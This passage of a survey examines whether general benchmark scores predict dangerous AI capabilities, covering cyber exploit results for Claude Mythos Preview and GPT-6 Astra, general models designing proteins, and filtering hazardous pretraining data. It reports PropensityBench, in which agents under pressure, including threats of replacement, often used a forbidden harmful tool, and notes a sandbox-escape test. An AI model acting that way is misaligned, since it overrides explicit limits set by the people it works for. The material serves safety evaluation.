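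## Do general test scores predict dangerous-capability scores?

Ordinary test scores might help people decide which general-purpose models to examine first for dangerous capabilities. The label "general-purpose" doesn't help, because it covers both a model that can barely hold a conversation and one that can take over a simulated company network. Developers publish scores in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming with almost every release, while a dangerous-capability evaluation may require virologists or security specialists. If scores on different tests rise together, and dangerous abilities rise with them, a single number could predict much about a model's dangerous abilities.

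### Turning many scores into one

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring models. Given a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, principal component analysis (PCA) measures how much of the variation one number per model could capture.

The analyst rescales each benchmark's scores to have the same average and spread, so that a benchmark with scores from 0 to 90 doesn't count for more than one with scores from 40 to 50. Each model then gets a new score, called the first component, which is a weighted sum of its rescaled benchmark scores. The software chooses the weights that spread the models out as widely as possible. (The squares of the weights must add up to one, since otherwise larger weights would always increase the spread.) The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and the software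 repeats this step until no variation is left. If the first component accounts for much of the variation and all its weights are positive, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and people call that component a general factor.

Its size depends on how closely the benchmarks agree. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks agree perfectly about the models, and a correlation near 0 means that a model's score on one is no guide to its score on the other. If there are $K$ benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation $r$, the first component's share of the variance is

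$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the general factor explains 75% of the variance in scores with two benchmarks, 60% with five and 52% with thirty. The general factor will therefore look stronger in a study with few benchmarks than in one with many, even if the models perform no more consistently.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's composite score, comes from a different calculation with a similar aim. PCA needs a full table, and real tables are full of gaps, because old models never took the new benchmarks and few people bother to give new models the old ones. To get round this, Epoch AI links 41 benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. If the same ten models all score higher on benchmark A than on benchmark B, then A is probably easier, and Epoch can compare a model that took only A with one that took only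 B. A model earns a higher index by doing well on harder benchmarks. In the usual formula for this kind of scale, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an $a_b$ of 0.2. A model with an index of 150 should score 50% on it, a model at 158 should score 83%, and a model at 130 should score about 2%.

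The scores are in arbitrary units. In Epoch AI's figures from May 2026, the first version of GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5 scores about 158. These scores are uncertain, with an interval of 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5.

The ECI can only rank models that can attempt several of its benchmarks. AlphaFold can't answer science exam questions, so it has no ECI score. A regulator therefore can't use the ECI to compare a chatbot with a biological design tool, even if it predicts dangerous capabilities well among chatbots.

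### How closely do benchmarks agree?

When Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind its index, the first component accounted for about half the variance. Every benchmark had a positive weight on this component, and the weights were fairly even. Among the twelve benchmarks that counted most, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Models score high on it if they do relatively well at office work and operating a computer, and low if they do relatively well at video and hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all from Anthropic, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

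Half the variance is a lot for one number to explain, but the rest remains unexplained. The figure is approximate because Epoch filled gaps in the table with estimates from similar models.

Epoch AI also calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, which compare only the order in which the benchmarks place the models. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance in one ranking that the other explains. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore typically leaves about 47% of the variance in its rank on another unexplained, or about 54% if the benchmarks are in different categories.

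If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73 and their scores roughly follow a bell-shaped distribution, the model that scores higher on one will also score higher on the other in about 77% of randomly chosen pairs. That is much better than the 50% expected from chance, but predictions of which model scores higher would still be wrong nearly a quarter of the time.

The ECI correlates more strongly with its own benchmarks, with a median of 0.90. This is partly circular, since the index is calculated from those benchmarks. For one benchmark the correlation is only 0.46, which leaves almost 80% of the variance unexplained. The safety concern is that the ECI might predict a dangerous capability as poorly as it predicts that benchmark.

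### How much of the agreement is just progress?

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed language models' benchmark scores the way psychologists analyse people's scores on a battery of intelligence tests. Across 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, one component explained 90% of the variance in scores. The equivalent figure for people is usually 40 to 60%.

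The number is so high partly because it is based on only five benchmarks and partly because the models come from different years. In a primary school, the children with the biggest feet tend to be the best readers, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Similarly, later language models are better than early ones at almost everything, so almost any two skills will appear to be correlated if the sample covers enough years.

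Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for 47% of the variance in school arithmetic scores and 72% in graduate-level science scores. Even if these two skills had nothing else in common, release date would produce a correlation of $\sqrt{0.47 \times 0.72}$, or about 0.58, between them. Epoch AI warns of a similar problem with its own correlations. One of its data sources includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), which would rank in much the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, whose rankings can differ more between benchmarks.

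To correct for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model scored above or below it. The first component's share dropped from 90% to 77%. All ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.71, so progress over time doesn't fully explain the general factor.

Whether to remove the trend depends on what you want to predict. The trend is most of the evidence you have about whether next year's models will be more dangerous than this year's. But it doesn't help you choose which of three models released this month to test first, so for that choice the relevant figure is the lower one, with the trend removed.

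The "fall" in Krakauer's title comes from splitting the models by period and analysing four of the benchmarks. One component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 80% among seven models in the following six months. The share fell to 64% after the arrival of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a long chain of steps before they answer. But that last figure rests on four models, too few for the usual significance test with four benchmarks. In Krakauer's firmer comparison, which uses all five benchmarks and seven models in each of the two earlier periods, the share fell from 92% to 77%.

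Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising. He may be right, but the fall could also come from models approaching full marks on a benchmark. The remaining differences between their scores are then mostly noise, which doesn't correlate with other scores. Krakauer notes that this eventually makes a benchmark useless for his method. Seven models per period are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

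After subtracting the general factor, Krakauer finds that most pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively, and he concludes that models gain one ability partly at the expense of another. But his average correlation of −0.24 is close to what the subtraction alone would produce. Removing what five benchmarks have in common forces each model's remaining scores to roughly cancel out, which gives an average correlation of about −0.25. The pattern of correlations is more informative than the average. Competition mathematics correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

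Model size can mislead in the same way as release date. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) discusses the "observational scaling laws" that Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Their method uses PCA to reduce many benchmark scores to a few capability numbers per model, then fits a curve from those numbers to the score on another task. An evaluator could in principle use such a curve to forecast a new model's score on a dangerous task before running the test. Kearns argues that the main component, or general factor, is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. An alternative statistical model, which treats size as one influence on several separate capabilities and allows for measurement error, predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately. If Kearns is right, the general factor is a real statistical pattern, but it may reflect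 little more than differences in model size.

### One ability, or many that developers pay for separately?

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, and either could produce the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, but the scores still rise together because developers do all of that work at once to meet customers' demand for models that can do many things.

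In the deep world, a model that improves at contract law and organic chemistry also improves at breaking into computers, whether or not anyone wants it to. A general index would then be a good warning system, because evaluators could work out roughly what index score corresponds to a dangerous skill and start testing as models approach that score.

In the contingent world, the index predicts dangerous capabilities only as long as developers keep paying for the same mixture of abilities. A company that focused entirely on software security could produce a model with a mediocre index and exceptional hacking skills, and a company that never paid for biology data could produce one with a high index and weak biology skills. Dangerous skills would mostly appear when they are similar to profitable ones. For example, finding flaws in code is similar to writing code, which has a much larger market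 than advice on handling viruses. A forecaster would learn more from the training data a company is buying than from its models' benchmark scores.

The Epoch essay leans slightly towards the contingent view. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The essay treats this as weak evidence and gives more weight to how much developers spend on training environments for particular industries. That isn't conclusive either, since such training might also improve other skills. Transfer experiments suggest a mixture, because practice at mathematics often helps with programming but the gains are very uneven.

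A better test would use an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and check whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on. Some dangerous-capability evaluations might come close to meeting this condition, because developers have no commercial reason to train a model to make pathogens more dangerous. But legitimate biology overlaps with the dangerous kind, so even a strong correlation there wouldn't prove that the deep view is right.

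### Does hazardous knowledge follow general ability?

In 2024, general test scores predicted dangerous-capability scores quite closely. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used PCA on twelve ordinary benchmarks to give each of 26 chat models a capability score. They compared this score with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm. The rank correlations were 0.875 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (The paper prints them as negative numbers because it counts less hazardous knowledge as a better score.) All three were higher than the capability score's correlation with GPQA, an ordinary science test, which was 0.78.

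The computing power used in training predicted hazardous knowledge about equally well, with correlations of 0.91, 0.83 and 0.86. This fits Kearns's suspicion about size. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, and scores on almost any two tests will correlate across such a range. The correlation is probably lower among today's leading models, which are much closer together.

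More recent evidence on biology and chemistry supports the same conclusion, but less directly. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial models from four families, released over 41 months. Hazardous knowledge rose within every family. Resistance to a manipulative user showed no such trend and differed markedly between models with comparable knowledge. When newer models did comply, their answers were no less usable than older models' answers. Across models, the correlations between knowledge, resistance and output severity were only 0.33 to 0.56. An automated judge scored resistance and severity. Its scores were about 20 points higher than human experts' on a 100-point scale, so Jin and colleagues use them only to rank models.

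Tests of whether a model can do something dangerous, rather than just whether it knows about it, are most advanced for cyber attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws rather than how well it finds them, into a cyber version of the ECI. It found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber scores over time. It did not compare models' cyber scores with their general ECI scores, so it doesn't show how well the general ECI would have predicted the cyber one.

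### Comparing how far open models lag

Open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, trail the best closed models. If general ability fully determined cyber ability, they should be equally far behind in both, so comparing the two gaps is an indirect way to check.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives lags on the general and cyber indexes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made its own comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate from Lyptus Research.

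| Scale | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General index | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK government cyber tests | most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK government cyber tests | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus cyber tasks | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Open models seem to be further behind on cyber than in general, by perhaps two or three months in 2026, though the methods differ a good deal. AISI finds the closed model that performs most like a given open one and counts the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because it has few such simulations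 and can't tell whether a model gets stuck from lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan.

Lyptus measures how long a human would take to do the tasks a model can complete. It estimates that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models also lag the best closed models by 5.7 months, so they can handle tasks about half as long.

The extra lag may be unrelated to danger. Epoch AI also tests whether models can reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, and open-weight models were about seven months behind on that test too. One possible reason is that developers of open models concentrate on the well-known benchmarks used to compute a general index, which would fit the contingent view. Whatever the reason, these models looked somewhat closer to the frontier on the general index than they were at hacking or reasoning about furniture.

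An error of two or three months is small compared with the progress of the past few years, but it matters to defenders. AISI treats the lag as the time they have to prepare before comparable abilities become available without safeguards. Someone who planned for four months when they had seven, or the reverse, would badly misjudge that time.

Cyber tests also rank models differently. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test based on known flaws, and beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn real flaws into working attacks. This may be partly because CyberGym has become too easy. Epoch AI suspects that the best models are already near its effective maximum, so small differences between their scores mean little.

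Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks but worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the simulated network. This resembles the second component in Epoch's data, which separated models good at long practical tasks from models good at mathematics and video. An index built mainly on the first component could miss the skill at long practical tasks that a model needs to carry out an attack on its own.

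A low rank doesn't make a model safe, either. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This compares GLM-5.2 with other models, but whether it can cause serious harm depends on what it can do. A model can fall quickly in the rankings as better ones come out, without losing any ability.

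### Behaviour and real users

General scores are a much worse guide to what a model will do than to what it can do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI gave it.

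*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measured many models' propensity to use forbidden tools. Each model worked as an agent on a task with a safe tool and a forbidden one, either of which would supposedly finish the job. The researchers told it explicitly what damage the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool then returned an error every time, while up to twelve messages put the model under growing pressure, for instance from a deadline or a threat to replace it. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model used the forbidden tool. Because the tools were simulated, a model didn't need any dangerous skill to make the harmful choice.

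On average, models used the forbidden tool in 46.9% of scenarios. This rate had a correlation of about 0.10 with the models' ratings on LMArena, where visitors vote for the answers they prefer, so the ratings account for about 1% of the variance. Higher-rated models behaved harmfully slightly more often, but the relationship is so weak that it is best treated as none. Popularity with visitors is an imperfect measure of capability, and a better one might give a somewhat different figure. Still, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both score about 147 on the ECI, yet o3 used the forbidden tool in 10.5% of scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%.

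Even propensity scores depend heavily on details such as a tool's name. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but left its function and the warnings unchanged, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

A model with high test scores may also give people little practical help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This doesn't rule out a small benefit, or a larger one from newer models or for people with more training. But it does mean that a high score on a written biology test is no substitute for measuring uplift. Laboratory work also takes practical skill, and a novice has to ask the right questions and recognise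 a wrong answer.

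## Do general models gain dangerous skills they were not specifically trained for?

When general and dangerous-capability scores rise together, the dangerous skills may be a by-product of general ability, or developers may be training for both. The best-documented case of an apparent by-product is the skill at cyber attack of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, largely because of this skill, but said it hadn't set out to teach it. If that is true, developers can build a dangerous model without trying to, and the abilities they wanted are a poor guide to what the model can do.

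### A jump in cyber skill

To break into a system through its software, an attacker usually has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't. Researchers at Anthropic found that their model Claude Mythos Preview could do both for previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*). They write that nobody explicitly trained the model for this, and that the skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

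An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding flaws but could rarely exploit them. The two models compare as follows:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in Firefox, from several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Complete takeovers of a program, from about 7,000 starting points in open-source software | 0 | 10 |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced | 67% | 83% |
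| ExploitGym: working exploits, from 898 known flaws | 15 | 157 |
| Simulated company network: average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

Carlini and colleagues ran the Firefox and open-source tests. The CyberGym scores are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, and the ExploitGym results are from Cheng, Lucas and colleagues' *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026). The network results are from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

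Mythos Preview improved much more at writing exploits than at reproducing known flaws. The Firefox result is limited because almost every success relied on the same two flaws and the test left out some of the browser's usual defences. But when Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. In all, it could exploit four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably.

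Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the AI Security Institute's expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours, but it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. In another test by outside experts, the model failed to find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated computer environment).

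The model may also help people who couldn't write an exploit themselves. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete working exploit by morning. This is an anecdote and doesn't measure how much the model helps such people, but a proper trial would look for this sort of result.

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the cyber trend, but the 90% interval runs from 3 to 13 months. The estimate is mostly about exploit writing, so it's less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws in May 2026 were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much searching. In curl, one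 of the most heavily audited code libraries, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

### Did its general score jump at the same time?

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its models' scores had risen along a fairly straight line until Mythos Preview scored above that line. Anthropic later estimated that the model was about 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or roughly five months ahead of it.

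Five months is well within Epoch AI's interval for the cyber jump, so most of that jump may reflect the model's general improvement. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's trend covers only its own models, while Epoch's covers models from many companies. Also, if Anthropic's internal benchmarks include cyber tests, the general score partly measures cyber skill. The general score is itself uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to test the model properly.

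How much Anthropic's progress sped up is even less certain. Anthropic fitted one straight line to its models' scores up to a chosen release and another to the scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the break comes at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it comes at Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the speedup to specific advances by its human researchers, which it has not disclosed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, finds the result unsurprising because Mythos Preview is larger than Anthropic's earlier models and should benefit from its size. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend, which fits his explanation.

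### GPT-6 Astra and HAWK

OpenAI had a similar case later in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a general-purpose model that met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In expert-led tests without the usual safeguards, Astra could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choice in hardened web browsers. Its scores on other tests rose by very different amounts from those of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model for cyber tasks:

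| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| SRE-Bench (working out what compiled software does) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (general) | 60.9 | 61.2 |

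OpenAI built the ExploitBench version with recent flaws in case models had seen the older ones in training. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both did far worse on this version, which may be because they had seen the older flaws, but the recent flaws may also be harder to exploit or the scoring stricter. Astra still scored about seven times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the two models scored almost the same on the general index.

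The attack on HAWK involved mathematics more than software. HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message or website is genuine, and its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. The researcher who worked with it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

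For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from $2^{64}$ operations to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew their proposal the day after Anthropic published its findings, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. The attack put no real system at risk, because nobody was using HAWK yet and its larger keys are still impractical to break.

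Mythos Preview found its attack on HAWK by searching known ideas more thoroughly. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would make an attack possible, but had not shown whether anyone could find that symmetry in HAWK. One copy of the model dismissed the idea as infeasible before another found it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an independent assessment, calls the attack very meaningful but finds no fundamentally new mathematics in it. Patient, expert-level use of known tools is still enough to be dangerous in a field with few experts.

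### Was the skill really untrained?

Contrary to Anthropic's account, Beren (2026) suspects in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* that the company trained the model directly on cyber attacks, using reinforcement learning. Attacks suit this method well because a program can easily check whether one has worked, and there is plenty of free software to practise on. The gains were largest in cyber, smaller in programming and smaller still in most other areas, which is what targeted training would produce.

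Beren calls this guess highly speculative and has no inside information. It also contradicts what Carlini and colleagues wrote, unless their word "explicitly" allows for security tasks within general programming practice. Anthropic knows how it trained the model, so its statement deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But Anthropic describes the training data only as a proprietary mix, and outsiders can't check the statement.

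A more modest objection seems stronger. The model's ability to attack was new, but Anthropic could have taught it most of the underlying skills without ever training it on an attack. To write an exploit, you have to read unfamiliar code, predict what it will do, run experiments and work out why they failed. A model practises all of this when it learns to write and repair software. Carlini and colleagues come close to agreeing, since they attribute the model's skill at fixing flaws and its skill at exploiting them to the same improvements.

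Mythos Preview did more than repeat attacks it had seen. In one test, Cheng and colleagues used 12 flaws in smart contracts (programs that manage cryptocurrency) that became public after every model's training data ended, and Mythos Preview exploited all of them. In another, it carried out a plan that two human specialists had privately discussed and dismissed as too complex. But solving a new problem doesn't show that the skill was untrained, because the model could have learned it by training on similar problems.

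Opus 4.6 could also program, yet it almost never produced a working exploit. Even if programming contains most of the skill, the ability to write exploits may have appeared suddenly partly because an exploit requires many steps in a row, and one failure can ruin it. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, it will complete the attack about 1% of the time, because $0.8^{20} \approx 0.01$. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will succeed in about 67% of attempts. Something like this happened in the simulated company network, where the average number of steps completed rose only from 16 to 22, but the number of complete attacks rose from none to 3 in 10.

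A sudden jump in exploit writing and the unevenness that Beren points to are therefore both weak evidence of targeted training. But if the jump happened because exploit writing takes many dependent steps, other long tasks should improve sharply too. GPT-6 Astra's results are mixed. It gained about 21 points on command-line work, which can involve many dependent steps, but less than two points on the software engineering test. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which doesn't settle whether it also trained the model on security tasks.

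If dangerous skills came with general ability alone, the jump in Mythos Preview's general score should have brought a jump in biology too. Anthropic found the model more capable in biology and chemistry than its predecessors, but its overall assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons stayed much the same. Astra likewise gained less than half a point on the life-science test. The biggest gains were in skills close to programming, and HAWK is close to mathematics, which developers also train heavily. This favours the view that the models extended skills their developers had trained, though a biology test may have a threshold that neither model had reached.

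An experiment could separate the explanations. A developer would train three copies of one pretrained model for the same amount, the first on general reasoning, the second on programming without security tasks, and the third on programming with them. It would then test whether each copy could write exploits for flaws that became public after the training data ended. If only the third copy could, the skill would need direct training, as Beren suspects. If the second did about as well as the third, programming practice would be enough. If the first also did about as well as the others, the skill would come from something broader. A small model might fail in all three versions, so the experiment would need a model that is already close to writing exploits, which makes it expensive.

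If practice at programming is enough to make a model good at cyberattacks, any company that builds a leading programming agent should expect it to gain that skill and should test for it, whatever the company intended.

### Can a general model design proteins?

Biology is a useful comparison because it already has strong specialised models, such as RFdiffusion, a design tool that creates protein shapes. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins through reasoning and code, without calling a specialised model to generate the design.

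A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. To make one that binds to a target, a designer chooses a shape that fits the target and then a sequence of amino acids that will fold into that shape. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins, and the model designed the shapes of small proteins to bind to them. For one target, it proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would support that interaction. Specialised models supplied the sequences and screened the candidates. The protein company Onava then tested 322 designs in the laboratory, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

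RFdiffusion's original 2023 paper reported a higher success rate of 19%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The two rates aren't directly comparable, because success rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers screen candidates and what they count as binding, and the two studies' targets only partly overlapped. GPT-6's success also varied widely by target. According to the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of its 35 successes were for a single target, and another target had only one.

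In a second laboratory experiment, the general-purpose model wrote sequences instead of designing shapes. It redesigned the binding loops of six antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound to the target. This task is easier because it starts from an existing antibody fragment. The two experiments cover both halves of protein design, but neither shows a general model doing the whole job on its own.

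The strongest result against RFdiffusion came from a different OpenAI model, an internal research model tested on MotifBench. In this test, a system designs proteins around a fixed structural piece and software judges the results. The internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2, the model used for the 322 laboratory designs, scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Nobody has yet confirmed the MotifBench designs in a laboratory. OpenAI warned in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, about an earlier specialised protein model, that such computer-based tests are often of limited value. It also acknowledges that its models may have memorised parts of some of the benchmarks in the GPT-6 study.

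It's unclear whether GPT-6 was trained to design proteins. OpenAI has trained models specifically for biology before, and it may have used similar data for GPT-6. But the study does show that a general-purpose model can now do work that recently required a biological design tool. The work wasn't dangerous, because the targets are proteins that matter in medicine and a designed protein isn't harmful just because it binds to one.

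In April 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a specialised life-science model restricted to approved customers. It scored 75.1% on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, while the general-purpose models GPT-5.4, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.2%, 72.8% and 55.0%. The specialist led the best general model by less than two points, while the general models differed from each other by up to about 18. BixBench probably makes general models look closer to specialists than they are in the rest of biology, because data analysis involves a lot of programming.

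General models have also been improving at biology more relevant to misuse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results with OpenAI's biological-risk filters turned off. On three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any model SecureBio had previously tested. It could also carry out protein-design workflows using other software.

### Where specialists still lead

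Specialised models still do better at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence, a kind of prediction OpenAI relied on to decide which designs were worth making. But GPT-6.2 did better at predicting how a small molecule fits into a protein, succeeding 93% of the time, compared with 50% for the specialised DiffDock-L, according to oaoage.

General models seem to take over specialist work fastest when they can easily check their own attempts. In software, a standard tool can detect whether an input has corrupted a program's memory. Anthropic used it to check the 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had reported in Firefox, and all of them were real. The HAWK attack was also easy to check because it could recover keys from a weaker version of HAWK within hours. Mythos Preview's improved attack on a simplified form of AES, a widely used encryption method, was much harder to check. The model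 found it in about a week, but nobody could run it in practice, so two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

Testing a protein design in a laboratory is slow and expensive, so researchers first use a specialised model to predict the result. A general model that can draft a design but can't predict the result well still needs the specialised model. This may keep specialised models ahead for longer in biology than in cyber, but it would be unwise to count on a long delay. Anthropic reports that within one year, language models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed.

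## Can a general model be made without a dangerous ability?

General-purpose models have become better at hacking and biology as they have improved overall, but developers may have been able to prevent this. If a developer can easily leave out one dangerous skill while keeping the model good at everything else, a general-purpose model isn't necessarily dangerous. The label "general-purpose" is more useful for predicting danger if leaving the skill out also ruins the model's programming or science, because any model that fits the label will then probably have the skill.

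Researchers first tried to remove dangerous knowledge from finished models. In 2024, Li and colleagues published the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge and an "unlearning" method, which trains a model further to scramble its internal activity on hazardous topics while preserving it on others. Later studies found that a little more training brings the knowledge back, as Rathi and Radford note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). The alternative is to filter hazardous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it.

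### How filtering works

In the main experiment, reported in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, and used the biology part of the WMDP test as a harmless stand-in for that knowledge.

They began with about 24,500 documents on the topics they wanted to remove. A language model listed technical terms from these documents, and a program then searched all the training data for those terms. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks.

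A keyword search can't distinguish a paper on enhancing a virus from a school worksheet that mentions pathogens. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier, partly on expert-labelled examples, to pick out the hazardous documents from those the search flagged. The search flagged 9.4% of the documents meant for the last stage of training. The classifier cleared almost half of these, leaving 5.0% of all the documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

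The researchers trained one model on all the data and others on filtered versions. For the main stage of training, they filtered the data by removing every document the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.4% of documents. For the last stage, they again removed every flagged document for one model, but for another they removed only the documents the classifier rejected.

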